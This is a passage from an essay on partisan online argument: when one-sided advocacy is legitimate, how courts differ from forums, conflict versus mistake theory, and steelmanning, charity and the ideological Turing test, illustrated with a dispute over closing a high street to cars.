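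Word counts can mislead as well. Brady and colleagues reported in 2017 that moral and emotional words help political messages spread. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested that idea again and found it predicted sharing no better than the absurd theory that messages spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. With enough posts, almost any feature of the text will correlate with sharing. The result for words about opponents is much larger, so it is less likely to be a coincidence of this kind, but it is still a correlation.

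Later work supports the finding but qualifies it. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) covers American partisan accounts around two events of July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties. Right after an event that threatened a party's own leadership, expressions of solidarity became much better predictors. An earlier paper, *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, covers the six months before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and found a similar shift towards solidarity after the invasion. People who feel under threat share messages that hold their side together. Such messages can spread without an opponent or a doubtful case, although a group uniting under threat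 may be unwilling to hear about its own mistakes.

Brady's group also studied whether likes and shares change what people write. In a 2021 paper, they analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users with a program trained to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger at something the writer thinks is morally wrong. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet expressed slightly more outrage afterwards. They estimated that doubling the usual response to a person's outrage increased that person's outrage the next day by 2 or 3%. In two experiments with a total of 240 people, participants on a simulated platform also learned to choose the kind of post that won approval. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to likes and seemed to follow the network's norms instead.

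This means that the medium does change people a little, which seems to contradict Bor and Petersen, but their study could have missed the effect. They compared each person's online and offline behaviour at one time. If likes teach somebody to be angrier and that person also becomes angrier offline, the two measures rise together and the comparison shows no difference. A gain of 2 or 3% would also be hard to see in a survey. Outrage also differs from hostility, since a person can be outraged by a real injustice, describe it accurately and threaten nobody. Brady's team didn't check whether users became less accurate as they became angrier.

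The closest test of the part of Alexander's theory about weak cases is a 2018 study of true and false news. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter and found that false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted. They thought this was because the false stories were more novel, but they didn't test whether people were divided over them. Fact-checkers mostly look at stories that somebody already doubts, so the sample also provides little evidence about stories nobody would dispute.

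Alexander's claim that controversial campaigns make people support the opposite out of spite is less well supported. He cites polls taken during a bitter argument over one police shooting, in which white Americans' confidence that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Their views may have changed for many reasons in those months, and experiments have mostly failed to find that unwelcome facts backfire. Disliked messengers may still have that effect. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, which party backed a ballot measure mattered more to people than whether they had read an argument for or against it. A campaign whose best-known spokesmen annoy half the country could lose support that way, even if its arguments persuade the people who read them.

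Rewards and quarrels seem to shape what people post and share, but the idea that the weakest cases spread furthest remains a plausible guess. To test it, researchers would need to rate how open to dispute many cases were before anyone shared them, and then see which ones spread. If Alexander is right, someone who knows a cause only through the case everyone is arguing about has probably seen one of its worst examples, and should look up a few undisputed ones before judging the cause.

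## When one-sided argument is legitimate

A campaigner could accept all of this evidence and still choose to argue one-sidedly. She wants the main street closed to cars, and the council votes in a month. If she admits that the closure will make deliveries harder, her opponents will quote her in a leaflet. She is posting to win the vote, not to find out what is true. Her reasoning deserves an answer because we accept something similar from lawyers, who argue one side for a living, as most defendants want them to.

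### The case for never conceding

The campaigner argues that public opinion affects what councils and governments do, and that her opponents won't admit the weak points in their own position. If she alone makes concessions, voters will hear about the drawbacks of her policy but not those of the alternative, so her honesty will help the worse policy. She also assumes, usually without saying so, that her policy is the better one.

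Public opinion affects policy, but a single comment hardly affects public opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* makes a similar point about selfish motives. Someone who would save $50,000 a year from a tax cut has little selfish reason to campaign for it if a million others already are, because one more campaigner barely changes the odds. Likewise, a resident who defends a bad argument in a thread of 400 comments does almost nothing for the closure, and the harm of having talked herself into it falls entirely on her. A newspaper columnist or petition organiser can reasonably claim more influence, and a small council may change its mind over a dozen letters. So the case for one-sided argument is strongest for people with an audience, who also do the most damage if they are wrong.

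The claim that opponents won't concede is often true, but partly because both sides believe it. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a reader compares the situation to a bad *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. As an invented example, suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a vote if both are candid, but only a 35% chance if it is candid and the other is partisan. Each side then does better by being partisan, whatever the other does. But if both are partisan, each still has a 50% chance, and the voters know less than if both had been candid.

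The 35% figure is based on the assumption that a lone concession hurts, but it may not. Suppose a reader can't tell whether a campaigner is candid or a loyalist, and thinks each equally likely. A candid campaigner calls 90% of sound arguments sound, and mistakenly says the same of 20% of unsound ones. A loyalist calls every argument for her side sound. When the reader sees the campaigner endorse an argument, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being sound is 0.95 to 0.60, or about 1.6. But if she has already publicly rejected a bad argument for her own side, which a loyalist never does, the reader can take her to be candid, and the ratio for her next endorsement is 4.5. She has given up one argument, but the reader now has more reason to believe all her others.

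Experiments on persuasion suggest that this is half right. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled many of them in 1999 and found that messages which raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages which left the objection unanswered were less persuasive. So the campaigner should mention the delivery problem if she can also propose a loading bay that opens before nine. If she has no answer, admitting the problem will probably lose her votes.

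Her unstated assumption is the weakest part of the case. Her opponents can justify their silence the same way, and at least one side is wrong about which policy is better. If there is a 70% chance that she is right, there is a 30% chance that hiding the drawbacks helps the worse policy. She may also be less likely to be right than she thinks, since preparing a speech for fifteen minutes was enough to shift what competitive debaters believed. The judgement that was supposed to justify her strategy becomes less trustworthy the more faithfully she follows it.

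Even if all her premises are true, they justify only omitting the drawback. She would need a much stronger reason to tell the shopkeeper that deliveries will get easier. Such reasons exist. For example, if a superstitious crowd is about to kill a prisoner, a bystander does nothing wrong by telling them that the omens forbid it, even if she thinks omens are nonsense. But she knows she is saying it for effect, and her own view of omens doesn't change.

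### What courts have that forums lack

Courts use one-sided argument on purpose. Each lawyer looks for whatever helps their client, and a judge or jury with no stake in the result hears both sides. The pseudonymous blogger Omniorthogonal (2018) observes that a lawsuit is still a conflict, though far less damaging than a blood feud. It is less damaging because it has rules.

The most important condition for legitimate one-sided argument is that the advocates don't decide the case. Their bias matters less when a neutral person decides it, provided that both sides take part.

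Advocates in court also have to disclose some of what hurts their case. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, if it bears on guilt or punishment. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false, and require them to tell the judge about binding law that goes directly against their client if the other side has not mentioned it.

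The two sides also need roughly comparable resources, because when one lawyer is much better than the other, what the judge hears mostly reflects the lawyers' skill rather than the merits of the case. In another 1963 case, the Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for people who face serious charges and can't afford one. That protection is only partial when the appointed lawyer has far too many clients.

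Even with these rules, the method can mislead. In an American experiment published in 1973, Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students investigate an invented case. Students who represented one side and found that the early evidence went against their client searched harder than investigators who represented neither side. As a result, the judge saw a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained. This distortion may be worth accepting to protect an innocent defendant, but someone who only wants to know what happened would not choose it.

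Competition among scientists works in a similar way. A researcher may be as attached to a theory as a lawyer is to a client, but rivals want to find any mistakes, and an editor from neither camp decides what to publish. Disclosure rules are weaker, though. Journals expect authors to describe their methods but don't always require them to share their data, as Ditto and colleagues found when they asked for some.

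Both institutions also settle in advance what the argument is about. *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton, 2003) points out that people who disagree about everything can't hold a debate. They have to share some premises and agree on what counts as a good argument, which data are relevant and how to decide who has won.

| What adversaries need | Court | Scientific journal | Open forum |
|---|---|---|---|
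| Somebody without a stake who decides | Judge or jury | Editor and referees, often from the same field | Undecided readers, if there are any |
| A duty to reveal unhelpful evidence | Yes, within limits | Methods always, data sometimes | None |
| Comparable resources | Partly, through appointed lawyers | Uneven | Whoever has the most time writes the most |
| An agreed question and standard of proof | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |

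Forum moderators, where they exist, usually judge manners rather than arguments. Readers do judge the arguments, but many chose the forum because they already agree with it. Resources are also uneven, since hostile users tend to post more than others.

Forums have an advantage over courts in that witnesses can speak without being called, which makes forums good at collecting facts. A van driver who has delivered to the main street for twenty years can say what happens there at eight in the morning, and neither camp can stop her. But forums lack a court's neutral judge and duty of disclosure, and someone who defends a one-sided thread by saying the truth will emerge from the clash is relying on both.

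### Biased speakers and good listeners

A more general reason may explain why argument between partisans can work. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to produce arguments and to judge those of others. Listeners need to learn from other people without being exploited, so they check whether the speaker is trustworthy and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by showing that the conclusion follows from things they accept.

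If reasoning evolved for arguing with others, as Mercier and Sperber propose, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much fairer when they evaluate them. A speaker trying to persuade someone gains little by listing reasons the other person might be right. The listener needs to tell good arguments from bad ones to avoid being fooled or missing something useful. Mercier and Sperber therefore see confirmation bias as a normal feature of making a case. A group can divide the work, with each person finding arguments for one side and the others checking them.

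There is evidence that people can judge arguments well when they have a reason to. In a 1979 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a compulsory exam in their final year. Some heard strong arguments, such as data on what graduate schools prefer, and others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam since graduate students have to. Students who would have to sit the exam found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones. In another study, mock jurors chose a verdict and then heard an alternative, which nearly all of them could argue against. People can usually find objections to someone else's view even when they fail to think of any to their own.

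The most striking evidence comes from a version of the *Wason selection task*, a card puzzle, in which people had to test a rule about personality and early death. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 4 could. About 10% of people get it right alone, but the figure reached 80% in groups.

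Some groups must have worked out the answer by talking, because if 10% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only 41% of groups of five would contain a solver. The other successes could be cases of what researchers call *truth wins*, where one person who sees the answer convinces the rest. Mercier and Sperber report that in many experiments on such problems nobody had the right answer at first, but several people were partly right, and the group kept the correct parts. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their answer only when somebody had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Offering money, even large amounts, doesn't produce the same improvement.

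This depends on the task and on whether the group's members disagree. Anyone can check the puzzle's answer once they have seen the explanation, but Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups' results on other kinds of task are very mixed. No resident can prove to the others that the main street should close as conclusively as one can prove that the 7 matters. When everybody already holds the same view, each person adds arguments for it, nobody examines them, and the group ends up more extreme. When members disagree, discussion often brings them closer together. The members of Save Our High Street already agree, so the group will probably reason worse than they would alone.

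People's judgement of other people's arguments is also less fair than the theory suggests. Edwards and Smith's students tried harder to refute the arguments they disagreed with. This fits the theory when the argument is bad, but a listener who looks only for flaws will be slow to accept a good one. The participants in the card experiments had no stake in the answer, and Petty and Cacioppo's students wanted to know whether the exam was a good idea. So it seems safest to say that people judge arguments well when they want the right answer, and that disagreement helps them find it.

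The evolutionary claim is more doubtful than the evidence about groups. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people may have evolved to reason in order to argue, but thinks they then came to use the ability to reflect and make important decisions. A person planning a journey alone, for example, reasons without an opponent. Even if Evans is right, the practical lesson still holds, because it depends on the experiments with groups.

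### Mistakes and clashes of interest

All of this assumes that people who argue are trying to answer the same question, but some aren't. If a street closure lets other people's children cycle safely but stops a shopkeeper's morning deliveries, she opposes it because it hurts her business, not because she has made a mistake.

Alexander described two ways of seeing politics in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, and credited a commenter with the distinction. *Mistake theorists* think of politics as medicine. The parties are doctors who disagree about what ails the country, so debate is essential and doctors should be free to criticise any drug. *Conflict theorists* think of politics as war between groups with different interests, so debate plays only a minor role. They regard open debate the way a soldier regards enemy leaflets urging him to surrender.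 Alexander gives the example of an employee asking for a raise. She and her boss may exchange arguments, but they both know they are on opposite sides, and the result depends mostly on how much power each has.

This kind of conflict theorist finds no fault in treating arguments as soldiers, because they see arguments as weapons. Alexander's post is partly an apology for having thought of such people as mistake theorists who had missed something obvious. He still judged their view less helpful in general, and Ngo (2018) disagreed in *In defence of conflict theory*.

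Other readers thought Alexander had drawn the line in the wrong place. One Marxist reader said that Americans plainly have both common interests and serious conflicts of interest, and that liberals tend to overlook the conflicts. Another took up his hospital example, where the owner is a drug company that suppresses bad news about its products, and said it supports conflict theory because a patient there ought to be suspicious. A third pointed out that people who think they are in a conflict still have to get the facts right. If you believe someone is paid to produce research that serves the rich, calling them a shill won't persuade anyone who finds the research convincing, so you also have to show where it is wrong.

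A person can believe that a dispute is a clash of interests without judging arguments by the side they help. Someone's interest explains why they make an argument but doesn't determine whether the argument is good. Suppose a delivery firm pays a consultant, who concludes that closing a street will ruin its shops. He would have said so whether or not it was true, so his opinion is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is about 1), and residents can reasonably ignore it. But his report may also include a count of the vans that stop on the street each morning. Anyone can check the count, so its value as evidence doesn't depend on who paid for it.

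Alexander had joked that whenever someone proposes taking a little from the rich, an expert appears with slides showing it would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt. A commenter under the post added an ending in which the public sees the rich rubbing their hands and ignores the slides, and then Yellowstone erupts and thousands die. The commenter wrote that evil people aren't magic, so a claim doesn't become false because they like it.

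The blogger Omniorthogonal objected to Alexander's wish for a politics without visible conflict, arguing that wars, lawsuits, arguments and coin tosses are all ways of settling conflicts, and that we can only choose the less harmful ones. John Schilling, another of Alexander's readers, defended the mistake theorist's side. He accepted that people selfishly pursue their interests, but thought that a negotiated deal is the best outcome for everyone in almost every real conflict. In his view, the facts, including how much power each side has, leave a fairly narrow range of possible deals, so failing to agree on one is usually a mistake. On this view, the shopkeeper and the cyclists have opposed interests, but both still need an accurate count of the vans.

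In his later post, Alexander argued that material interests explain surprisingly little. Old people were most at risk from Covid, yet they supported lockdowns slightly less than young people did. Concern about inflation showed no pattern by income, though economists expect inflation to hurt lenders and help debtors. He thinks people mostly adopt the politics that makes them feel good about themselves and their group, then use motivated reasoning to defend it. This is a good reply to someone who explains every opinion by material interests, but a weaker one to Omniorthogonal. People who fight over whose group deserves respect are also in a conflict, and their motivated reasoning is a mistake caused by that conflict.

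### Whether arguing makes people opponents

The metaphor of argument as war led some philosophers to ask whether arguing has to be a fight. In a paper first published in 1983, Moulton criticised what she called the Adversary Method in her own profession, philosophy. Philosophers who use this method believe the best way to test a claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. They reason, plausibly, that a claim that survives extreme criticism is more likely to be right than one that hasn't faced it, and that any milder test would favour the claim.

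Moulton accepted this as one method among several but objected to philosophers recognising no other, because it works best on isolated claims, and most beliefs belong to a system. If a critic defeats one argument for a conclusion, the conclusion's supporters can patch the argument or put more weight on the others. Supporters of a vague claim can also put off every counterexample until they have worked out the details. She thought that losing a public debate is seldom a good reason to drop a belief, because the loser can always blame their performance. Socrates, she argued, looked for premises that the other person accepted and showed them that their own beliefs led to a different conclusion, so that they could think again. His success depended on convincing that person, not the bystanders.

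Trudy Govier tried to rescue what was worth keeping. In a 1999 book she distinguished *minimal adversariality*, the logical opposition between a claim and its denial, from *ancillary adversariality*, which includes hostility, name-calling, dogmatism and intolerance. The hostility is optional. Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, restates the steps by which she had tried to show that the logical opposition isn't:

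1. I hold X.
2. I think X is correct.
3. I think not-X is incorrect.
4. I think that people who hold not-X are mistaken.
5. If I argue for X, I argue against not-X.
6. People who hold not-X are my opponents on this question.

She now calls this model flawed. Someone might argue for X without believing it, just to see whether a case can be made, and critics doubted that the last steps followed. She also accepts that politeness, which she had recommended to arguers, has different rules for women and men and across cultures. But she still thinks that every argument is adversarial in the minimal sense, because anyone who seriously tries to support a conclusion has to deal with the objections to it.

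Scott Aikin similarly holds, as Govier reports, that anyone who supports a claim is committed to answering every challenge to it, and that this is closer to pacifism than to war, since people settle the matter with words. His *Fallacy Theory, the Negativity Problem, and Minimal Dialectical Adversariality* modifies Govier's account to answer its critics. Other philosophers say that people who inquire or deliberate together need only cooperate. Katharina Stevens and Daniel Cohen reply that without opposition we persuade ourselves too easily that the reasons favour us. They would like every discussion to include an "angelic devil's advocate", who raises all the right objections and never goes too far, though they admit nobody quite fits the description.

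I can hold that the street should close, think that the people who disagree are mistaken, and call them my opponents, without concluding that all their arguments are bad. That conclusion doesn't follow from any of Govier's six steps, since even a false claim can have some real evidence in its favour. People who treat arguments as soldiers draw it anyway. This distinction is useful for online discussion because people can avoid the extra step and still disagree as firmly as they like.

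### Refusing to argue

Objections may deserve answers, but Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people don't have to hear out every argument. He thinks it is sometimes right to be closed-minded towards an argument. He counts people as closed-minded if they wouldn't become less confident in their view even after spending a good deal of time on the argument, finding each step convincing and failing to find a flaw.

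A clever proof that 1 equals 0 shouldn't make anyone doubt arithmetic, even if they can't find the error, and a magic trick shouldn't convince them that a hat produced a live rabbit. Fantl extends this to controversial questions in politics, religion and science, where he says you often know that an argument is misleading without knowing where it goes wrong. He argues that you shouldn't engage with such an argument open-mindedly, since you would be willing to move towards a falsehood. In many situations you shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either, because you would have to pretend to be persuadable, be disrespectful, or achieve nothing. He concludes that you often shouldn't engage at all, with exceptions such as when an error is easy to correct or when someone needs to challenge demeaning speech.

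His most interesting claim is that amateurs may have more right to be stubborn than experts, and Bayes' rule helps explain why. Suppose a layman would find no flaw in 95% of sound statistical arguments, and none in 80% of misleading ones, because he can't follow the statistics. Failing to find a flaw then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If an expert would find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments but only 5% of misleading ones, the ratio is 19, and she should change her mind a great deal. The layman should still adjust his belief a little, and several independent arguments should move him further. But if he began with good reason to be nearly certain, the change would be too small to justify an evening's reading.

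Fantl's case depends on the person really knowing. He holds that the felt obviousness of a belief can sometimes be a source of knowledge, which is worrying because people who are wrong feel just as sure. He opens the book with Bertrand Russell's warning that in practice there is almost always too little open-mindedness, and that warning applies to his own conclusion.

Someone who uses Fantl's argument honestly applies it to arguments for his own view too. If a layman can't judge a statistical argument against his view, he can't judge one for it either. A resident who dismisses the opponents' traffic model because he doesn't understand it, but shares his own side's model, is applying Fantl's argument selectively.

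### Telling an advocate from a soldier

A lawyer in court and a commenter who treats arguments as soldiers may both present only one side, so we can't tell them apart by their arguments alone. They differ in how they judge those arguments. Open advocates like the lawyer choose which arguments to present, but they let people know they are doing so, and they don't let that choice decide how good they think each argument is.

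The test is therefore to ask the person, outside the role, which argument against their side is the strongest and which argument for it they would drop. A good defence lawyer can answer at once in private, because a lawyer who doesn't know the weak points of a case is likely to lose it. Someone who treats arguments as soldiers will say that the other side has no strong argument, or will offer a weak one. The person's response when somebody else raises a drawback also matters. An advocate may say that the benefits are worth it, or that other people can argue that point, but she won't say that a sound objection is false.

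The answers aren't conclusive. A practised campaigner may keep a harmless concession ready, and people don't step out of a role easily, as Spamann found with his law students. A judgement that somebody wrote down before taking a side is better evidence than one given afterwards, and so is a record of rejecting an ally's bad argument when doing so was to their disadvantage.

Suppose a bicycle shop owner posts, "I sell bikes and I want this street closed," and lists five benefits. Readers know to look elsewhere for the drawbacks, and if she agrees when the baker points out that deliveries will be harder, she has done nothing wrong. Her neighbour posts the same five benefits as a fair summary of the evidence, tells the baker he is imagining the problem, and accepts every argument for the closure. The neighbour is treating arguments as soldiers, even if all five benefits are real.

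## Stating the other side's view fairly

To answer an opponent, a person first has to know what the opponent thinks. Someone who treats arguments as soldiers tends to skip this step, because a crude version of an opposing view is easier to beat. Four norms are meant to prevent this, and people often confuse them. *Charitable interpretation* means choosing the most reasonable meaning a speaker might have intended. Under *Rapoport's rules*, critics restate a view to its holder's satisfaction before they attack it. *Steelmanning* means building the strongest version of an opposing argument before answering it, even if nobody on the other side has made it. Someone passes the *ideological Turing test* if they can state an opposing view so well that judges take them for a believer.

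### Where the norms come from

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, while asking how we work out whom a name refers to. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March and married Boadicea. Wilson advised taking "Caesar" to mean whoever makes the most of these statements true. That is Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about Boadicea. Charity therefore began as a way to find out what people mean, even when they are partly mistaken. Other philosophers have since asked listeners to assume that a speaker's statements are true, that their arguments are valid or that they have something interesting to say. These assumptions can conflict, since the most interesting reading of a remark is often not the truest.

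Anatol Rapoport was a game theorist who wanted opponents in the Cold War to understand each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett condensed his advice into four steps, which The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) quotes:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points you agree on, especially any that most people would dispute.
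3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett recommended the steps partly because they make an opponent more willing to listen to the criticism. Rapoport's 1960 version also asked people to look in themselves for the faults they saw in the opponent. Dennett's list leaves this out, so someone can follow it while arguing to win. In experiments, having people restate each other's positions helped on some issues and in some situations but not others. A later section covers concession and empathy in Reddit threads.

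Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed the ideological Turing test in a post for Econlib (2011). In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge can't reliably tell it from a human. The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan suspected the opposite, at least among people with doctorates in the social sciences, and suggested a test. He would join five real liberals in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. If readers were only guessing, an impostor would get about one vote in six.

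Caplan thought a fair contest had to compare like with like, such as professors with professors or entertainers with entertainers. One of his readers pointed out that people with minority views have an advantage because they hear the majority's view all the time. Similarly, a cyclist who also drives could pass as a driver more easily than a driver who has never cycled could pass as a cyclist. Passing may therefore be better evidence of exposure to a view than of open-mindedness.

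Caplan also made the bolder claim that a position is less likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly all of them accept it. But people often study a view because it attracts them. Most people who can explain astrology in detail probably believe in it, and their belief is very little evidence for astrology.

### One comment, four replies

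Suppose the baker posts this under the council's announcement: "Another closure nobody asked for. The bread won't get through, and by Christmas we'll be a street of candle shops." He has a reason that he only hints at. When the council closed nearby Mill Street to cars, its grocer and butcher left within three years and gift shops replaced them. He thinks closures attract visitors, and visitors don't buy bread. A supporter of the closure who tried each norm might write:

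| Norm | Her reply | Who decides whether she got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable interpretation | "You mean that the council didn't listen to traders, that deliveries will be harder and that some shops may fail." | Nobody in particular |
| Rapoport's rules | "You think a closure swaps shops that residents use for shops that visitors use. I agree that Mill Street lost its grocer, and I hadn't known about the butcher. But a supermarket opened nearby that year." | The baker |
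| Steelmanning | "The best objection is that lorries will use School Lane instead, which is narrow and full of children at half past eight." | She does |
| Ideological Turing test | "Mill Street is lovely now, and you can't buy a loaf on it. A visitor buys one candle. I need people who come in every day." | Other traders who oppose the closure |

The charitable reply tones down the baker's exaggerations but misses his point, because it treats the candle shops as a colourful way of saying that business will be bad. The second and fourth replies state his point correctly, and she would probably have had to ask him before writing them. They differ in purpose, since one goes on to disagree with him and the other contains nothing he would dispute.

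The School Lane reply is a good argument that the council should hear, but the baker never made it. It concerns children's safety, which the supporter already cares about. If she then proposes to ban lorries at school times, she may believe she has answered the best case against the closure, while the baker still expects to lose his customers.

The last column of the table matters most for someone who treats arguments as soldiers. A steelman is the easiest of the four to get wrong without noticing, because the same person chooses the argument, builds it and decides that it is strong. In Edwards and Smith's experiments, people judged arguments to be weaker when they disagreed with them, so her sense of the other side's best argument may already be skewed.

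### Whether to repair an opponent's argument

The School Lane reply illustrates the main criticism of steelmanning, that it may replace what the opponent believes with something the steelmanner finds plausible. *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) collects several statements of this criticism. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky thought that steelmanning was for people who have heard only a garbled version of an idea, such as a popular guru's account of quantum mechanics, and wonder what a competent person might say. Doing it to someone you respect implies that they can't make their own case.

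Rob Bensinger argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, so if we answer it generously instead of accurately, we get it wrong. We also hide mistakes, because if I quietly replace your bad argument with a better one, neither of us notices that yours was bad. He would keep steelmanning as a way of brainstorming, provided people admit that they are changing the subject. He thinks most discussions should consist of learning about the topic, trying to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, and looking for *cruxes*, the claims that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. For him, passing the test means getting the other side's beliefs and reasoning right, whether or not one can imitate their jargon.

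Bensinger is more critical of charity, because people use the word to mean both being friendly and being accurate, and these can conflict. Suppose 70% of the people who write "the bread won't get through" mean that deliveries will be harder, and 30% think no van will be able to reach the shop. A reader who assumes they all mean the same thing will misread 30% of them by choosing the sensible meaning, or 70% by choosing the silly one. He wants readers to correct their bias towards the silly meaning without acquiring the opposite bias.

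People can also invoke charity to deflect criticism. If a critic shows that a claim has absurd implications, its defender can call the critic uncharitable and leave without offering a better reading. Bensinger briefly considers the defence that this vagueness lets people drop a bad claim without embarrassment by saying they had meant the sensible version. He still concludes that we would do better without the word "charity".

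Zack Davis (2024) thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, he argues that passing the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) requires a model of what somebody else thinks about the world, when he usually wants to know about the world itself. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to would be a good use of his time. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass as him before they speak, because that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes.

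In Davis's view, people who want the truth routinely repair each other's arguments. If a criticism of my view is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, I learn about the weakness only if I make the repair. Programmers do this constantly when they accept a colleague's suggestion with a few changes. Davis makes two exceptions. He would ask someone to restate his view if he suspected they cared more about winning than about the truth. He also admits that some people who believe they are steelmanning produce worse arguments than the originals, and he thinks they should try the ideological Turing test first. But he sees any need for the test as a sign that a discussion has gone wrong. Since people seem to tend towards arguing to win when they have an audience, his exceptions may cover a large share of online threads.

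Davis later complained that his community had praised fixing opponents' arguments in 2008 and condemned it by 2017, merely because two prominent members said it was bad. That is unfair to Bensinger, whose post gives reasons. Several readers of the exchange suggested steelmanning positions and using the ideological Turing test for people, which seems right. A council deciding about the street needs to hear about School Lane, regardless of who raises it. A neighbour who wants a compromise the baker could accept needs to know about Mill Street. She can meet both needs by checking his view with him and then raising School Lane as her own point. If she instead presents School Lane as his objection and refutes it, people reading the thread will wrongly think she has answered him.

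All this checking takes time. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016) observes that critics almost never restate a view to its holder's satisfaction, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. But he finds it extremely useful when they do, because he often has to form a quick impression of a scientific or philosophical debate he doesn't know. In a thread with hundreds of silent readers, ten extra minutes from one writer could save many other people the work of figuring out what the two sides think.

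### Students who had to pretend

Dennett's claim was about the opponent who hears their view restated, while most of the recent experiments test how restating a view affects the person who does it.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned Caplan's idea into a game for students at a large American university. They surveyed the students on six contentious issues, such as reproductive rights and public health mandates, and chose those who had a definite view and were willing to discuss it. They randomly assigned half to argue for their own side and half for the opposite side. Of the 203 students in the final analysis, 153 debated and 50 wrote essays.

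Everyone had 25 minutes to prepare. The debaters then argued with a partner for another 25 minutes in an anonymous text chat. Both partners held the same view, but one pretended to disagree. Other students read the chats and essays and judged who had argued best and who was pretending. Students could roughly double their payment or course credit if the judges found them persuasive and sincere.

The researchers measured two things before the exercise, right after it, and again at a follow-up, typically about two weeks later. One was the student's stance on the issue, on a five-point scale. The other was how warmly they felt towards people on each side, of which the researchers used the colder rating. In this table, positive numbers mean warmer feelings or a move towards the other side's position, and brackets mark results that could easily be chance:

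| | Change right after arguing the opposite side | Change at follow-up | How much more than students arguing their own side, right after | The same, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, essay | 0.45 | (−0.15) | 0.56 | (−0.13) |
| Warmth, debate | 0.26 | 0.37 | (0.10) | (0.21) |
| Stance, essay | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Stance, debate | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.42 | (0.21) |

A change of 0.91 in stance is nearly a full step, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree". The warmth figures are harder to interpret. Gamba and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100, but groups this small could not give such precise averages on it, so they presumably analysed a scale with far fewer steps. The share of students who felt warmer is clearer. Among those who wrote an essay for the opposite side, it was about 60% right afterwards and 38% at the follow-up. Among those who debated for the opposite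 side, it was in the mid-forties at first and close to half later.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that live debate is crucial to making the drop in animosity last, but their evidence is weak. They randomly assigned students to sides, but not to debates or essays. The debates took place in the 2023–24 academic year and the essays in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election that may have affected how students felt about their opponents. Only 13 of the students who had written for the opposite side remained at the follow-up, and the researchers say they don't have enough data to tell whether the groups' changes in warmth differed.

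Students who debated for their own side also warmed a little, and the difference between them and the students who pretended to hold the other view could be due to chance at both measurements. The lasting warmth might come from having an anonymous and fairly polite debate, whichever side a student argued. The experiment also had no group that did nothing, so some of the change might have happened without a debate. People chosen for their definite views tend to give slightly more moderate answers the next time they are asked, although the students who wrote essays for their own side hardly moved.

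The best-supported result is that arguing the opposite side shifts people's stance, probably through self-persuasion. The shift isn't necessarily an improvement. Like Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters, the students moved towards a position because they had been randomly assigned to defend it. The exercise may help someone who has heard and repeated only one side for years, since it makes them look for reasons they had ignored. But a student whose first view was correct may have ended up further from the truth.

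How well the students performed did not predict how much they changed. The students the judges found most persuasive or most sincere did not warm to their opponents more than the others did, and if anything their stance shifted slightly less at first. Gamba and colleagues infer that preparing matters more than succeeding. But the judges were other students from the same session, whereas Caplan wanted judges who hold the view, so we can't tell from this result whether someone who really understood the other side would change more.

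### Arguing with a chatbot

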